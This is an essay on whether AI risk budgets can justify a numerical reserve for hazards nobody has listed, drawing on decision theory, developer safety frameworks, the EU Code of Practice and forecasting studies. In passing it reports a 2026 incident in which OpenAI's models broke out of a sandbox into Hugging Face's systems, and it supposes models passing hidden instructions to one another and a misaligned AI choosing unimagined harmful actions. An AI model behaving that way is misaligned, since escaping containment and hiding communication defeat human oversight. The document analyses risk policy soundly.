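# Whether a numerical reserve for unknown AI hazards can be justified

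## What a reserve for unlisted hazards is

A catastrophic risk budget is the total probability of catastrophe that a government or company will accept over some period. The government or company divides that probability among the dangers it has identified, and holds back any activity whose combined risk exceeds the total. In artificial intelligence, the activity is training or releasing a highly capable model. The dangers people usually name are help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks, and models that their operators can no longer control.

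Such a budget covers only the dangers somebody has thought of, and AI developers expect others. Their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, lists preparing for "capabilities and risks that have not yet emerged" among the differences between AI safety frameworks and traditional risk management in *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025).

One response is to leave part of the total unassigned, as a reserve for hazards missing from the list. Critics call any figure for this reserve arbitrary and falsely precise. Defenders answer that a budget without a reserve already assigns zero to unknown hazards.

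### The terms and the rule

Risk tolerance is the highest total probability of catastrophe over a stated period that a decision-maker will accept. A risk budget is that total, to be divided among hazards, models, developers or periods. A listed hazard is a possible cause of catastrophe that the risk assessment names and estimates. An unlisted hazard is one that the assessment omits because nobody has thought of it. The reserve is the part of the budget that the decision-maker holds for unlisted hazards.

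Write $T$ for the tolerance, $R$ for the reserve, and $p_1, \dots, p_n$ for the assessed probabilities of the listed hazards. A model passes if

$$p_1 + p_2 + \dots + p_n \le T - R$$

and fails otherwise.

Here is an invented example; none of its figures comes from a real assessment. A regulator sets a tolerance of 100 in 100,000 a year, or one in a thousand, for catastrophes from a certain model. Its assessors put biological misuse at 20 in 100,000, cyber misuse at 15, and loss of control at 25. The listed risk is therefore 60. Whether the model passes depends on the reserve:

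| Reserve | Left for listed hazards | Listed risk | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 60 | Pass |
| 20 | 80 | 60 | Pass |
| 50 | 50 | 60 | Fail |

The model and the evidence about it are the same in every row, but the result changes once the reserve exceeds 40. A regulator who cannot tell whether to reserve 20 or 50 for unlisted hazards therefore cannot use this rule to decide whether to allow the release.

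Adding the probabilities slightly overstates the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year, because it counts a year with two catastrophes twice. If the hazards are independent, the exact figure is 59.99 instead of 60.

The rule leaves open what happens to the reserve when someone discovers a new hazard. Suppose the reserve is 20 and researchers find a fourth hazard, which the assessors put at 25, raising listed risk to 85. If the regulator keeps the reserve at 20, the model now fails, since only 80 is left for listed hazards. If the regulator uses the whole reserve to cover the discovery, the full 100 is available and the model passes. Treating the reserve like a contingency fund in this way assumes that finding one missing hazard leaves fewer to find, but the discovery could equally be a sign that the list was less complete than everyone supposed.

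### What falls outside the reserve

An underestimated hazard is a listed hazard whose assessed probability is too low. If the true figure for loss of control in the example were 50, the assessors would have made a serious mistake about a hazard on their list, and the remedy would be better testing or more cautious estimates.

The July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, involved a hazard that was already listed, though it can look like an unlisted one. Stelling, Murray and colleagues found in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) that OpenAI's safety framework tracked autonomous replication and the undermining of safeguards as risks. People had misjudged how well the sandbox, a sealed-off environment for running a model, would hold. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes that the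 company should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models.

A hazard that assessors considered and then excluded is not an unlisted hazard either. Stelling and colleagues report that the developer Cohere explicitly excludes radiological and nuclear risks and risks from autonomous or self-replicating models because it considers research into their likelihood still immature. If Cohere is wrong about that, it can put them back on the list and estimate them. Nobody can give a current example of an unlisted hazard in the strict sense, because naming the hazard would add it to the list.

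Decision theory distinguishes Knightian uncertainty from unawareness. Under Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, people know the possible outcomes but cannot assign probabilities to them. Unawareness means that nobody has thought of some of the possible outcomes. A regulator who accepts that loss of control could happen, but thinks the figure of 25 is guesswork, faces Knightian uncertainty. The reserve is meant for unawareness, where nobody has yet identified a hazard to assign a figure to.

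### What developers have put in writing

The rule starts from a tolerance, which hardly any developer has stated. The fullest evidence is a December 2025 study by Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management. They scored the safety frameworks that twelve companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, published after the 2024 AI Seoul Summit. They used 65 weighted criteria on how each company identifies, analyses, treats and governs risk, with scores from 0% (no mention) to 100% (exemplary). Two researchers did the initial scoring, and two more checked the scores for consistency between companies.

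Almost every company scored below 10% on setting a risk tolerance. The exceptions were Meta at 22%, OpenAI at 16% and xAI at 13%. No company came near the study's ideal, which is a probability multiplied by a severity per unit of time, such as a less than 1% chance of more than $500 million in economic damage in a year.

The companies that scored better had described the harm. Meta earned 75% on one criterion for naming the outcomes it must prevent, such as widespread economic damage from automated fraud. xAI set a threshold of more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism, though it set none for loss of control. OpenAI defined severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. These companies have told the public what they count as a disaster, but they haven't stated how probable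 a disaster they would accept, which a risk tolerance also requires.

In the same study, every company scored between 0% and 10% on having a process for finding risks it had not already identified. Amazon and G42, a developer in the United Arab Emirates, suggested that red-teaming (adversarial testing by experts) might reveal new risks, and NVIDIA mentioned testing for "emerging risks", but none described a deliberate search for new kinds of risk.

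The scores need to be read with some care. Stelling and colleagues looked only at published frameworks, so a company with a tolerance in its internal papers would still score badly. They took their criteria from an earlier proposal that three of them had helped to write. That proposal favours quantified tolerances, so a company loses marks if it thinks such numbers are meaningless. The study also discloses that SaferAI had contributed to G42's framework.

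Some of the texts have also changed since the study, which covers version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic replaced that policy with version 3 in February 2026, and OpenAI was rewriting its own framework by August, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). The scores for those companies may be out of date, but the general picture probably still holds. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a non-profit's scorecard of AI companies, credits five large developers with fuller frameworks but finds that these sometimes lack quantitative thresholds. It recommends that Anthropic replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk.

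A missing total matters as much as the missing tolerance, because a company cannot hold back part of a total it does not have. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), a survey of unsolved questions in the field, reports that developers mostly judge each risk separately and that their criteria for the combined risk are often absent or implicit. It gives a good reason for this, which is that economic losses, deaths, damage to public trust and violations of rights do not share a unit. A catastrophic risk budget avoids this problem by counting only events above one threshold of severity and treating them all alike. The risks can then be added, but the total does not reflect how much worse one catastrophe can be than another.

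### The safety margin in the EU Code of Practice

The closest thing to a reserve in an official text is in the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission released in July 2025. The Code is voluntary, but analysts at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explain that developers have a strong reason to sign it because EU regulators will presume that a company following the Code complies with the AI Act.

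Under Measure 4.1 of the chapter on safety and security, signatories must lay down criteria for deciding whether a model's systemic risks (the Code's term for large-scale harms from the most advanced models) are acceptable. The wording, in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the text, is that signatories apply those criteria to "each identified systemic risk", incorporating a "safety margin". The margin has to be appropriate for the risk. It also has to allow for several kinds of error and change:

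- the source of the risk may change, for example because the model becomes more capable after the assessment;
- the assessment may be faulty, because testers failed to draw out everything the model can do or because similar assessments have been inaccurate in the past;
- the safeguards may not work as well as hoped, because someone gets round them or switches them off.

The Code sets no figure for any of this.

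Unlike a reserve, a margin applied to each listed risk shrinks when the list omits a hazard. If the regulator in the invented example adds 50% to every estimate, listed risk rises from 60 to 90, and the model still passes against a tolerance of 100. A careless developer that has never thought of loss of control would have a listed risk of only 35, so its margin would be 17.5 instead of 30. A reserve of 20 would stay at 20 for both developers.

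Measure 4.1 can be read in a way that brings it closer to a reserve. Signatories must also determine whether "the overall systemic risk" is acceptable, and a history of assessments that missed whole categories of danger would surely count as a limitation of such assessments. A regulator could argue from this wording that the margin should cover hazards nobody has identified. The text allows that reading but does not require it, and most of its examples concern errors about risks already on the list. For unlisted hazards, the Code relies on duties to search for new risks and to monitor models after release.

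People who have tried to turn the Code into a working document have taken the narrower reading. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, wrote its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) for a hypothetical developer. The draft gives each systemic risk its own margin but puts no number on any of them. METR also notes that the Code requires signatories to have a method for judging overall risk but doesn't prescribe one. One approach it suggests is a tolerance of "no more than 10% chance per year" that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. This tolerance specifies a probability and a period, but it covers only one named outcome. Practice may fall short of even the narrower reading, since *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* finds that developers often fail to include safety margins at all.

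### Whether anyone has published a figure

As of December 2026, no developer, regulator or standards body is publicly known to have set a numerical reserve for unlisted AI hazards. One may still exist, because a company could have given the EU's AI Office a figure that was never published. Signatories of the EU Code must describe their safety margins in reports to the Office, but, as CSET notes, they need to publish only summaries, and only under limited conditions.

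Developers publish other kinds of numbers, some of which are test scores. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) describes a developer that commits to keeping the share of restricted biology and chemistry questions its model answers below 1 in 20, and its model's rate of dishonesty on the MASK benchmark below 1 in 2. These figures concern listed hazards and measure behaviour in a test. Turning them into a yearly probability of catastrophe would take a good deal of further modelling.

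Others are limits on capability. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports that in November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on ceilings based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and stay below them until people can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. About a week later, OpenAI called on developers to prove they have adequate safeguards before crossing each new capability threshold, according to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* (2026). A ceiling like this might prevent some unlisted hazards because it limits the whole model rather than one use of it, but it is not a share of a risk budget and could not be subtracted from a tolerance.

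Even a proposal that uses the term "risk budget" can leave out the reserve. *CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026), a proposal for monitoring AI systems in use, defines risk as expected harm, the sum over all possible outcomes of each outcome's probability times its severity. It then divides that risk among a system's datasets, hardware and models, and sets the budget equal to the sum of those components' limits, with no share left over. It allows for further components, such as human oversight or interactions between AI systems, but someone has to name a component before it can have a limit. The paper covers deployed AI in general, not catastrophe, so the omission is no argument against a reserve, but it shows how easily a budget can end up covering only named sources of risk when its definition of risk includes every possible outcome.

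### What "justified" can mean

Someone who asks whether a reserve of 20 in 100,000 is justified may be asking whether it is accurate, that is, whether unlisted hazards add about 20 in 100,000 to the yearly probability of catastrophe. Experience would be very slow to settle this. Suppose a thousand comparable models, with independent risks, each ran for a year. The probability that none of them would have a catastrophe from an unlisted cause is about 82% if the true figure is 20 in 100,000, and about 61% if it is 50. A year without such a catastrophe would therefore barely help a regulator choose between a reserve of 20, with which the model in the example passes, and a reserve of 50, with which it fails.

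They may instead be asking whether the reserve is sensible as a decision rule. People judge a speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour by what happens on roads that have it, though it isn't an estimate of anything. Someone who defends a reserve as a rule has to show that decision-makers who hold back 20 do better than those who hold back nothing, or 50, or who use some method without a reserve. The comparison has to count both the dangerous models they stop and the useful ones they delay. The figure of 20 doesn't have to be accurate for the rule to pass this test. The argument about the implicit zero is mostly about the reserve as a decision rule, since it compares a budget with a reserve to one without.

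Or they may want to know whether a public authority could defend the figure to those it binds. A regulator that blocks a release with a reserve of 50 must explain to the developer why it did not choose 20. If it chooses 20, it must explain that choice to the people who would suffer in a catastrophe. In neither case is it enough to appeal to an official's good instincts. AI companies seldom face this demand at present because, as CSET points out, the EU Code lets them decide for themselves what level of risk is acceptable, provided they decide in advance. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* contrasts this with aviation in the United States, where the Federal Aviation Administration, not the manufacturers, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents.

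A figure can be justified in one of these senses and not in another. A gifted forecaster might hit on the right number but be unable to explain it, so the number would be accurate but no authority could impose it. A regulator might set a round number after open consultation, apply it equally to everyone, and be able to defend the procedure in court, while knowing that the true risk could be ten times higher or lower. Critics usually object to false precision and arbitrariness together, but the two objections need separate answers. False precision is an objection to the reserve as an estimate. Arbitrariness is an objection to choosing one figure over nearby ones, and it matters most when an authority has to impose that choice on others. Justifying the reserve as accurate also requires assuming that a hazard nobody has thought of can have a probability, an assumption the other two senses perhaps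 don't need.

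## Whether an unlisted hazard can have a probability

A critic might dispute the size of the regulator's reserve, 20 in 100,000. A more basic objection is that no figure can be right, because a hazard nobody has thought of has no probability to estimate.

### Knight, Keynes and Norway in the year 3000

Economists have argued about unmeasurable probabilities for a century. In 1921 Frank Knight distinguished measurable risk from what is now called Knightian uncertainty, which cannot be measured. The same year, John Maynard Keynes argued in *A Treatise on Probability* that some probabilities have no numerical value. He gave his best-known examples in 1937, when he wrote that the odds at roulette are exact and even the weather is only moderately uncertain, but that nobody has a scientific basis for calculating the chance of a European war or the price of copper in twenty years. "We simply do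 not know," he wrote. He added that people have to act anyway, so they behave as if they had done the calculation.

In 1983 the political theorist Jon Elster wrote that a political scientist, if pressed, could state a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, and asked whether anybody would even consider acting on it. An expert's number may show only that the expert was willing to answer.

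The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has defended Knight's distinction as one that regulators need. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025), a paper on assessing the risks of advanced AI, cites him for the view that Knightian uncertainty is persistent and irreducible. One of his examples is the chance that AI will cause horrific harm within fifty years. There is no record of past cases from which to calculate it, and he doubts that anyone has grounds for choosing 10% over 40%. He concedes that pure uncertainty is rare in regulation, since officials can often place a probability within a range, such as 1% to 5%, even if they can't choose a figure within it.

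All of this applies to listed hazards too. The regulator's assessors put biological misuse at 20 in 100,000 a year, although they have no series of AI-assisted pandemics from which to calculate a frequency. If a probability has to rest on observed frequencies, neither the reserve nor any other entry in the budget is justified. A critic who accepts 25 for loss of control but rejects 20 for unlisted hazards needs a reason that applies only to unlisted hazards.

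### What a bet reveals

According to a well-known argument, everyone already has a probability for everything. The philosopher Frank Ramsey set it out in 1926, and the statistician Leonard Savage developed it in 1954. Suppose you would pay at most €30 for a ticket that pays €100 if it rains tomorrow. If these sums are small to you, you are acting as if the probability of rain were 30%. Ramsey and Savage showed that if a person's choices among gambles satisfy certain consistency rules, those choices fit a set of probabilities.

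People whose betting prices break the rules of probability can lose money for certain. Someone might sell, for €30, a ticket that pays €100 if it rains and, for €60, a ticket that pays €100 if it stays dry. A buyer who takes both pays €90 and collects €100, so the seller loses €10 whatever the weather. Milton Friedman accepted Savage's view and rejected Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty, arguing that we may treat people as if they assigned a numerical probability to every conceivable event.

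If Friedman is right, a regulator has a probability for unlisted hazards whether or not it writes one down. But its decisions may reveal very little about that probability. In the invented example, the listed risk is 60 and the tolerance is 100, so a regulator that approves the model behaves as if unlisted hazards add at most 40. An official would approve the model whether they believed the figure was 1 or 39.

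The economist Daniel Ellsberg found a deeper problem in 1961. In his example, there are two urns, each with 100 balls. One holds 50 red and 50 black, and the other holds red and black in an undisclosed mixture. You name a colour and win a prize if you draw it. Many people prefer to draw from the urn with the known mixture, whether they bet on red or on black. By Savage's reasoning, they must think that red and black each have a probability below one half in the other urn. But this is impossible, because the two probabilities have to add up to one.

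Ellsberg reported that many of these people kept their preferences after thinking them over, though a follower of Savage will say that they are making a mistake and should correct it. They dislike betting when they don't know the odds, which isn't obviously irrational. If it is rational, a regulator can have sensible preferences about AI models without a single probability for unlisted hazards, and the betting argument cannot show that the regulator already had one.

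Even when choices yield a number, it describes the person choosing. Sunstein points out that someone could work out probabilities from his two Labradors' decisions about cars and strangers, but that the dogs still face real uncertainty. Catastrophes are also awkward to bet on because a winner might not be alive to collect, so we could learn little about a buyer's beliefs from a low price for the bet.

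I draw a weaker conclusion from Ramsey and Savage than Friedman did. A regulator may adopt a probability for unlisted hazards. The rules of consistency then restrict what else it can believe, but they don't determine which probability it should adopt.

### An event that nobody can break down

Ellsberg's bettors know that the ball will be red or black. A person facing an unlisted hazard is more like someone who doesn't know what colours are in the urn, or whether it contains only balls. This is unawareness, which Sunstein sets aside to concentrate on Knightian uncertainty.

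Carpenter and colleagues see unawareness as the central difficulty with advanced AI, which they compare with medicine. A regulator who worries that a new drug will damage the liver knows what liver damage looks like and how serious it is, and mostly needs to find out how often the drug causes it. Medicine took more than a century to build the vocabulary, diagnostic tools and reporting systems that make this possible. With AI, they write, "even the relevant events cannot be fully enumerated". They conclude that probabilistic reasoning then loses much of its meaning, since a standard probability model needs events that people can describe and distinguish.

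The main answer to this is to describe the event by its consequence, as in "some hazard that is not on the list causes a catastrophe this year". If the regulator has defined a catastrophe as, say, more than a thousand deaths, people can tell whether one has happened, investigate its cause and check that cause against the list. At the end of the year, exactly one of three things will be true: there was no catastrophe, every catastrophe had a listed cause, or at least one had an unlisted cause. A regulator can describe all three without naming any unlisted hazard.

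People often give rough probabilities to events they describe only vaguely. *Beyond Uncertainty* (Steele and Stefánsson 2021), a philosophical book on decisions made with incomplete awareness, gives the example of someone deciding whether to cycle or drive to work. She might give a rough probability to "some unusual road incident" without considering whether it would be a collision between cars or a flock of swooping magpies. She could name some incidents if she tried, whereas the regulator by definition can't name an unlisted hazard. But Steele and Stefánsson regard the difference in abstraction between everyday descriptions and "something not on the list" as one of degree.

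### When the list changes

One objection to this answer is that a probability seems useless if the meaning of the event changes every few months. If researchers add an entry to the list between January and June, "a hazard not on the list" refers to a smaller set of hazards in June than it did in January.

Putting a date on the list deals with most of this. "A catastrophe in 2027 from a cause missing from the list of 1 January 2027" has the same meaning however many hazards people discover during the year. The dated event also gives the regulator a way to catch its own mistakes. When someone discovers a hazard, the old unlisted risk splits in two:

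$$P(\text{unlisted, old list}) = P(\text{new hazard}) + P(\text{unlisted, new list})$$

The sum here, like the budget, leaves out the tiny chance of two catastrophes in one year. Suppose the assessors had put unlisted risk at 20 in 100,000, and they now put the newly discovered hazard alone at 25 in 100,000. A part cannot be more probable than the whole, so by their new estimate the 20 was too low. They have to raise the old estimate to at least 25, and higher if they think more hazards are missing.

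Even when the list is dated, the probability of an unlisted hazard depends on how broad the entries are. Many surprises will count as listed if "loss of control" means any harm from a model that its operators cannot stop, but far fewer will if it means a model copying itself to outside servers. Two regulators with the same knowledge could therefore give different probabilities to "something not on the list", and both could be right about their own list. If one regulator copies another's reserve, the number means little unless it copies the list too.

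### Whether evidence can bear on the unknown

The more serious objection concerns evidence. Philosophers of science encountered this problem when they tried to assign probabilities to scientific theories. The probabilities must add up to one, so some probability must go to the possibility that every theory proposed so far is false. Abner Shimony called this remainder the catch-all in 1970.

Scientists ordinarily revise the probability of a theory $H$ after seeing evidence $E$ by Bayes's theorem:

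$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E)}$$

The term $P(E \mid H)$ is the probability of seeing that evidence if the theory is true. Scientists can work this out for a proper theory because it makes predictions, but a catch-all makes none. A physicist in 1890 could say how well an experiment fitted either of two rival theories, but not how well it fitted "some theory nobody has invented". The philosopher Wesley Salmon called the probability of the catch-all utterly intractable. Shimony's solution was to leave the catch-all out and calculate only within the set of theories under investigation. A regulator who did the same would assess the listed hazards and say nothing about the rest.

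De Canson (2024), in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, replies that people can know a good deal about a possibility without knowing what it contains. In her example, someone who has heard of novels and poetry collections, but never of short stories, receives a wrapped book from a friend. If the friend loves experimental literature, the recipient can conclude that the book is probably neither a novel nor poetry, without knowing what else it might be. Similarly, a physicist who knows how many respected theories were later abandoned has reason to doubt today's theories. De Canson adds that many familiar possibilities are just as hard to assess, since the recipient might have no idea whether a novel is more likely than a book of poems.

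I think her reply works against anyone who says that evidence can never bear on a catch-all. The regulator is also better placed than Shimony's physicist, because its catch-all is an event and not a theory. A catastrophe from an unlisted cause either happens in a given year or does not, so a probability for it predicts how often such catastrophes should occur across many models and years.

Evidence about the list itself can help too. Suppose an assessor thinks it equally likely that the list is nearly complete, with unlisted hazards adding 10 in 100,000, or badly incomplete, with 90 missing. Her estimate is the average, 50. She pays for a search, which she expects to find a new hazard with probability 90% if the list is badly incomplete and 10% if it is nearly complete. If the search finds nothing, she becomes 90% confident that the list is nearly complete, and her estimate falls to

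$$0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times 90 = 18$$

If instead it finds a hazard worth 5, she becomes 90% confident that the list is badly incomplete. Even after she moves the 5 to the list, her estimate of what is still missing rises to

$$0.9 \times (90-5) + 0.1 \times (10-5) = 77$$

She needed a starting estimate and had to know how good her search was, but she didn't have to know what the missing hazards were. All the inputs here are invented, and a real assessor would struggle to defend hers. De Canson's examples don't help much with this. They show that "something else" can be likely or unlikely, but not how to tell 20 in 100,000 from 50 in 100,000.

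### How much belief to hold back

A regulator that accepts all this might hope for a rule for how much probability to reserve for hazards no one has thought of. The best-known rule in the field is reverse Bayesianism, from the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø. Under this rule, people who become aware of new possibilities should keep the ratios between the probabilities of the old ones. Before the assessors discovered the fourth hazard, they had biological misuse, cyber misuse and loss of control in the ratio 4 to 3 to 5. If asked which hazard would be to blame for a catastrophe, they would have given biological misuse 20 chances in 60, or 33%. Once they add a fourth hazard with 25 chances, biological misuse's share drops to 20 in 85, or about 24%. The other two shares shrink by the same proportion, so the ratio is still 4 to 3 to 5.

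Steele and Stefánsson reject this rule as a general requirement of rationality. It could go wrong with AI. If the new hazard were a way for models to pass hidden instructions to one another, learning of it might well make assessors more worried about loss of control without changing their view of biological misuse. In any case, the rule only governs what happens to old probabilities after a discovery, so a regulator could follow it with a reserve of 0, 20 or 50.

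Steele and Stefánsson come closer to the regulator's problem when they discuss people who expect to discover that they have missed something. They are wary of a catch-all that means "every other way the world might be". To define it, a person would need a universal set of possibilities from which to subtract the ones she can name, and it is hard to see how she could have one. They allow a more modest "subjective catch-all", which stands for a broad class of possibilities that she can't yet specify but thinks she may have left out. The reserve seems to fit this description, since the regulator has already defined the class of catastrophes and only has to subtract the listed causes from it.

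Their main example is a plan to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. A policymaker lists all the outcomes she can think of, and in every one of them she would rather go ahead than not. She may still refuse, because she fears an outcome she can't describe. Let $d_i$ be how much better going ahead is than refusing under listed outcome $i$, and let $d_u$ be the same difference under the catch-all. She refuses when

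$$\sum_i P_i d_i + P_u d_u < 0$$

Every $d_i$ is positive, so $P_u d_u$ must be negative and large enough to outweigh the rest. A model can therefore look acceptable on every listed hazard and still fail. Refusing to go ahead is consistent with ordinary expected-utility reasoning, and an observer could infer that she takes the unknown seriously. But the observer learns only about the product of $P_u$ and $d_u$, and cannot tell whether she thinks a mild surprise is quite likely or a terrible one is barely possible. A risk budget counts only events above a fixed level of severity, which removes some of this ambiguity.

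Philosophers disagree about whether everyone ought to reserve some probability for possibilities they haven't thought of. De Canson argues that standard Bayesian theory, which treats beliefs as probabilities that people revise as evidence comes in, already includes such a catch-all for everybody. Steele and Stefánsson want their general theory to cover people who have no idea that they might be missing something, so they use a catch-all only for those who expect surprises. A regulator considering a reserve expects surprises, so both positions allow it to assign a probability, but neither provides a figure. The regulator could start with work that Steele and Stefánsson mention by the economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin, who base the probability on a person's past experience of being caught unaware.

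### Writing the scenarios and pricing them

Carpenter and colleagues suggest making the list of hazards longer. They divide harmful events into those that have happened, those that people have imagined, and those that "God alone knows". They propose an institution that keeps moving events out of the last group by imagining them.

They take their model from American terrorism insurance. In 2024 a federal programme asked insurers to suppose that a car bomb containing 100 pounds of TNT and 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium had exploded at a particular street corner in Atlanta at eleven on a Tuesday morning. Insurers had to estimate their losses from property damage, interrupted business and workers' compensation, although nothing like it had ever happened in any city.

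For AI, an agency would write scenarios in the same detail. In one of the paper's examples, a terrorist uses a model to design a nerve agent, makes it in a borrowed laboratory and spreads it through the New York subway. Experienced underwriters would then estimate how often to expect such an event and how much damage it would do. The agency would combine their estimates with those for events that have already happened, publish the result and write another scenario. The writers and the underwriters would be different people, so that the underwriters could give a frightening but far-fetched story a very low probability.

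In the simplest version, the expected yearly loss from large events is

$$\hat\lambda_O \hat\xi_O + \hat\lambda_I \hat\xi_I$$

where $\lambda$ is how many events to expect in a year, $\xi$ is the average loss from each, and the subscripts stand for observed and imagined events. Suppose underwriters expect a certain scenario once in 4,000 years, with a loss of $40 billion. It adds $10 million a year. Carpenter and colleagues compare this with an analyst who does no systematic imagining and picks up only a fraction $\pi$ of the imagined risk. If $\pi$ is 0.3, that analyst misses $7 million of the $10 million. For a risk budget, only the frequency matters. Once in 4,000 years is 25 in 100,000, which the regulator could enter on its list like any other hazard.

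This would be a real improvement on current practice, since Stelling and colleagues found little in developers' published frameworks about searching for new kinds of risk. But the terrorism programme is a weaker precedent than it looks, because it asks insurers mainly for the size of the loss, while the regulator needs the probability, which is much harder to check when the event has never occurred. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that without an observed catastrophe there is "no reality check" on the underwriters. Their calculation assumes the resulting errors in the loss estimates average out to zero, which is optimistic if the underwriters all share the same assumptions.

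The procedure also gives no estimate of the risk that the reserve is meant to cover. Carpenter and colleagues subtract unimagined events from total risk before they start, so the formula has no term for them. They treat the risk from events that remain unimagined as a given that the process cannot estimate. Each new scenario takes something out of the unimagined group, but as the assessor's search showed, finding a hazard can be a good reason to think that more are missing. New hazards may also appear as AI develops. Carpenter and colleagues add that a misaligned AI system might favour harmful actions precisely because people had not imagined them, and they suggest keeping some scenarios secret for that reason.

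They also worry that people whose job is to imagine disasters will become overconfident and underestimate what they have missed. A regulator could guard against this by recording how often each new round finds a kind of hazard that earlier rounds missed. If new kinds keep turning up, the list is far from complete. If they stop, the team may have found every kind of hazard or may have run out of ideas, and the regulator can't tell which from the record.

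## The case against choosing a number

A critic can accept that unlisted hazards have a probability and still think that no regulator should act on an estimate of it. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take this view of a related number, the probability that AI will wipe out humanity. They oppose governments using such forecasts to justify costly restrictions, but they accept that companies may find them useful, and they do not object in principle to giving unprecedented events a probability. Their objection would therefore apply to a regulator that uses a reserve to block a model, but not to a developer that keeps one for its own purposes.

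### Past cases, theory and judgement

According to Narayanan and Kapoor, a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic in three ways. The first is to point to past cases, as a car insurer does when it looks up the accidents of similar drivers. The second is to reason from a theory. Nobody has observed a very large asteroid impact, but scientists can estimate how often they happen by extrapolating from data on thousands of small ones. They can also calculate how much dust it would take to darken the skies and ruin the world's harvests. The third, for a forecaster with neither cases nor a theory, is to ask the sceptic to trust their judgement.

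Narayanan and Kapoor think people can estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe only by judgement. People have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as comparable cases, but none of these helps predict whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Some researchers have theories, based on guesses about the brain, of how much computing power human-level AI would need, but those theories don't address loss of control.

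A forecast can be very uncertain even when data is plentiful. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal uses a catalogue of over 13,000 terrorist attacks across fifty years, in which the number of deaths follows a regular statistical curve. Extending the curve to the death of everyone on Earth gives a 3 in a billion chance that a terrorist attack causes extinction in the next fifty years. But the recorded attacks span about three orders of magnitude in deaths, and the extension adds seven more. A slight downward bend in the curve would make the chance at least a thousand times smaller.

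A reserve faces a further difficulty. Narayanan and Kapoor quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argues that anyone assessing a rare catastrophe must allow for errors in the assessment, and that this allowance often outweighs everything else. They agree, but add that no model can estimate the probability that it is itself wrong, or the risk if it is. Let $m$ be the probability that an assessment has missed something important, and $r$ the yearly probability of catastrophe from whatever it missed. The reserve should then be

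$$R = m \times r$$

If $m$ is 1% and $r$ is 2%, the reserve is 20 in 100,000, and the model in the invented example passes. If $m$ is 5% and $r$ is 1%, the reserve is 50 in 100,000, and the model fails. Nothing in the assessment would help a regulator choose between these pairs.

The best reply is that the evidence for $m$ can come from outside the assessment. A meteorologist can find a weather model's errors by comparing its old forecasts with the weather that followed, but not by running the model again. Similarly, a record of what earlier risk assessments missed would provide some evidence of how often such assessments miss things, provided the earlier cases are similar enough.

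The argument, like the doubts of Knight and Keynes, also counts against the figures for listed hazards, though less heavily. Assessors can test whether a model resists shutdown or helps a novice with a virus and adjust their estimates accordingly, but they can't design a test for a hazard nobody has described. The argument applies only to figures offered as estimates, and a regulator that adopts 20 as a rule doesn't claim that past cases or theory support that number.

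### What forecasters answered

Narayanan and Kapoor take their main evidence about judgement from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which they consider the best exercise of its kind. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants included experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biology and other risks, as well as superforecasters, who have a record of accurate short-range predictions, mostly about politics and economics.

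Rose Hadshar explains in an account written with the institute that participants made their own forecasts and then refined them in teams, over four stages. They also wrote out their reasons, and the institute gave prizes for good ones. Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 in time to reward it, so for distant years the institute used a method it called reciprocal scoring, which rewarded people for predicting what the other participants would say.

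The median answers on AI were far apart:

| Event caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of people die within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people survive | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Estimates varied widely around the median in each group. A quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, and a quarter put it at 0.25% or less. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the highest quarter of expert estimates are at least 100 times the lowest quarter of superforecaster estimates.

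If the risk of the first event were the same every year from 2022 to 2100, the superforecasters' 2.13% would come to about 28 in 100,000 a year and the experts' 12% to about 164. A government with a tolerance of 100 in 100,000 a year for all AI would be well within it if the superforecasters were right, but well over it if the experts were. The government couldn't work out how much to reserve for unknown hazards from either figure, because participants gave a single probability for all AI catastrophes, without separating listed causes from unlisted ones.

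Reciprocal scoring might have helped to choose between the groups. People who were better at predicting others' answers tended to give lower risks, and the top fifth of AI experts put the first event at 3% by 2100 instead of 12%, though that fifth was only five people. Hadshar adds that superforecasters scored better than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, which may just mean that they are a small community whose members talk to each other a lot.

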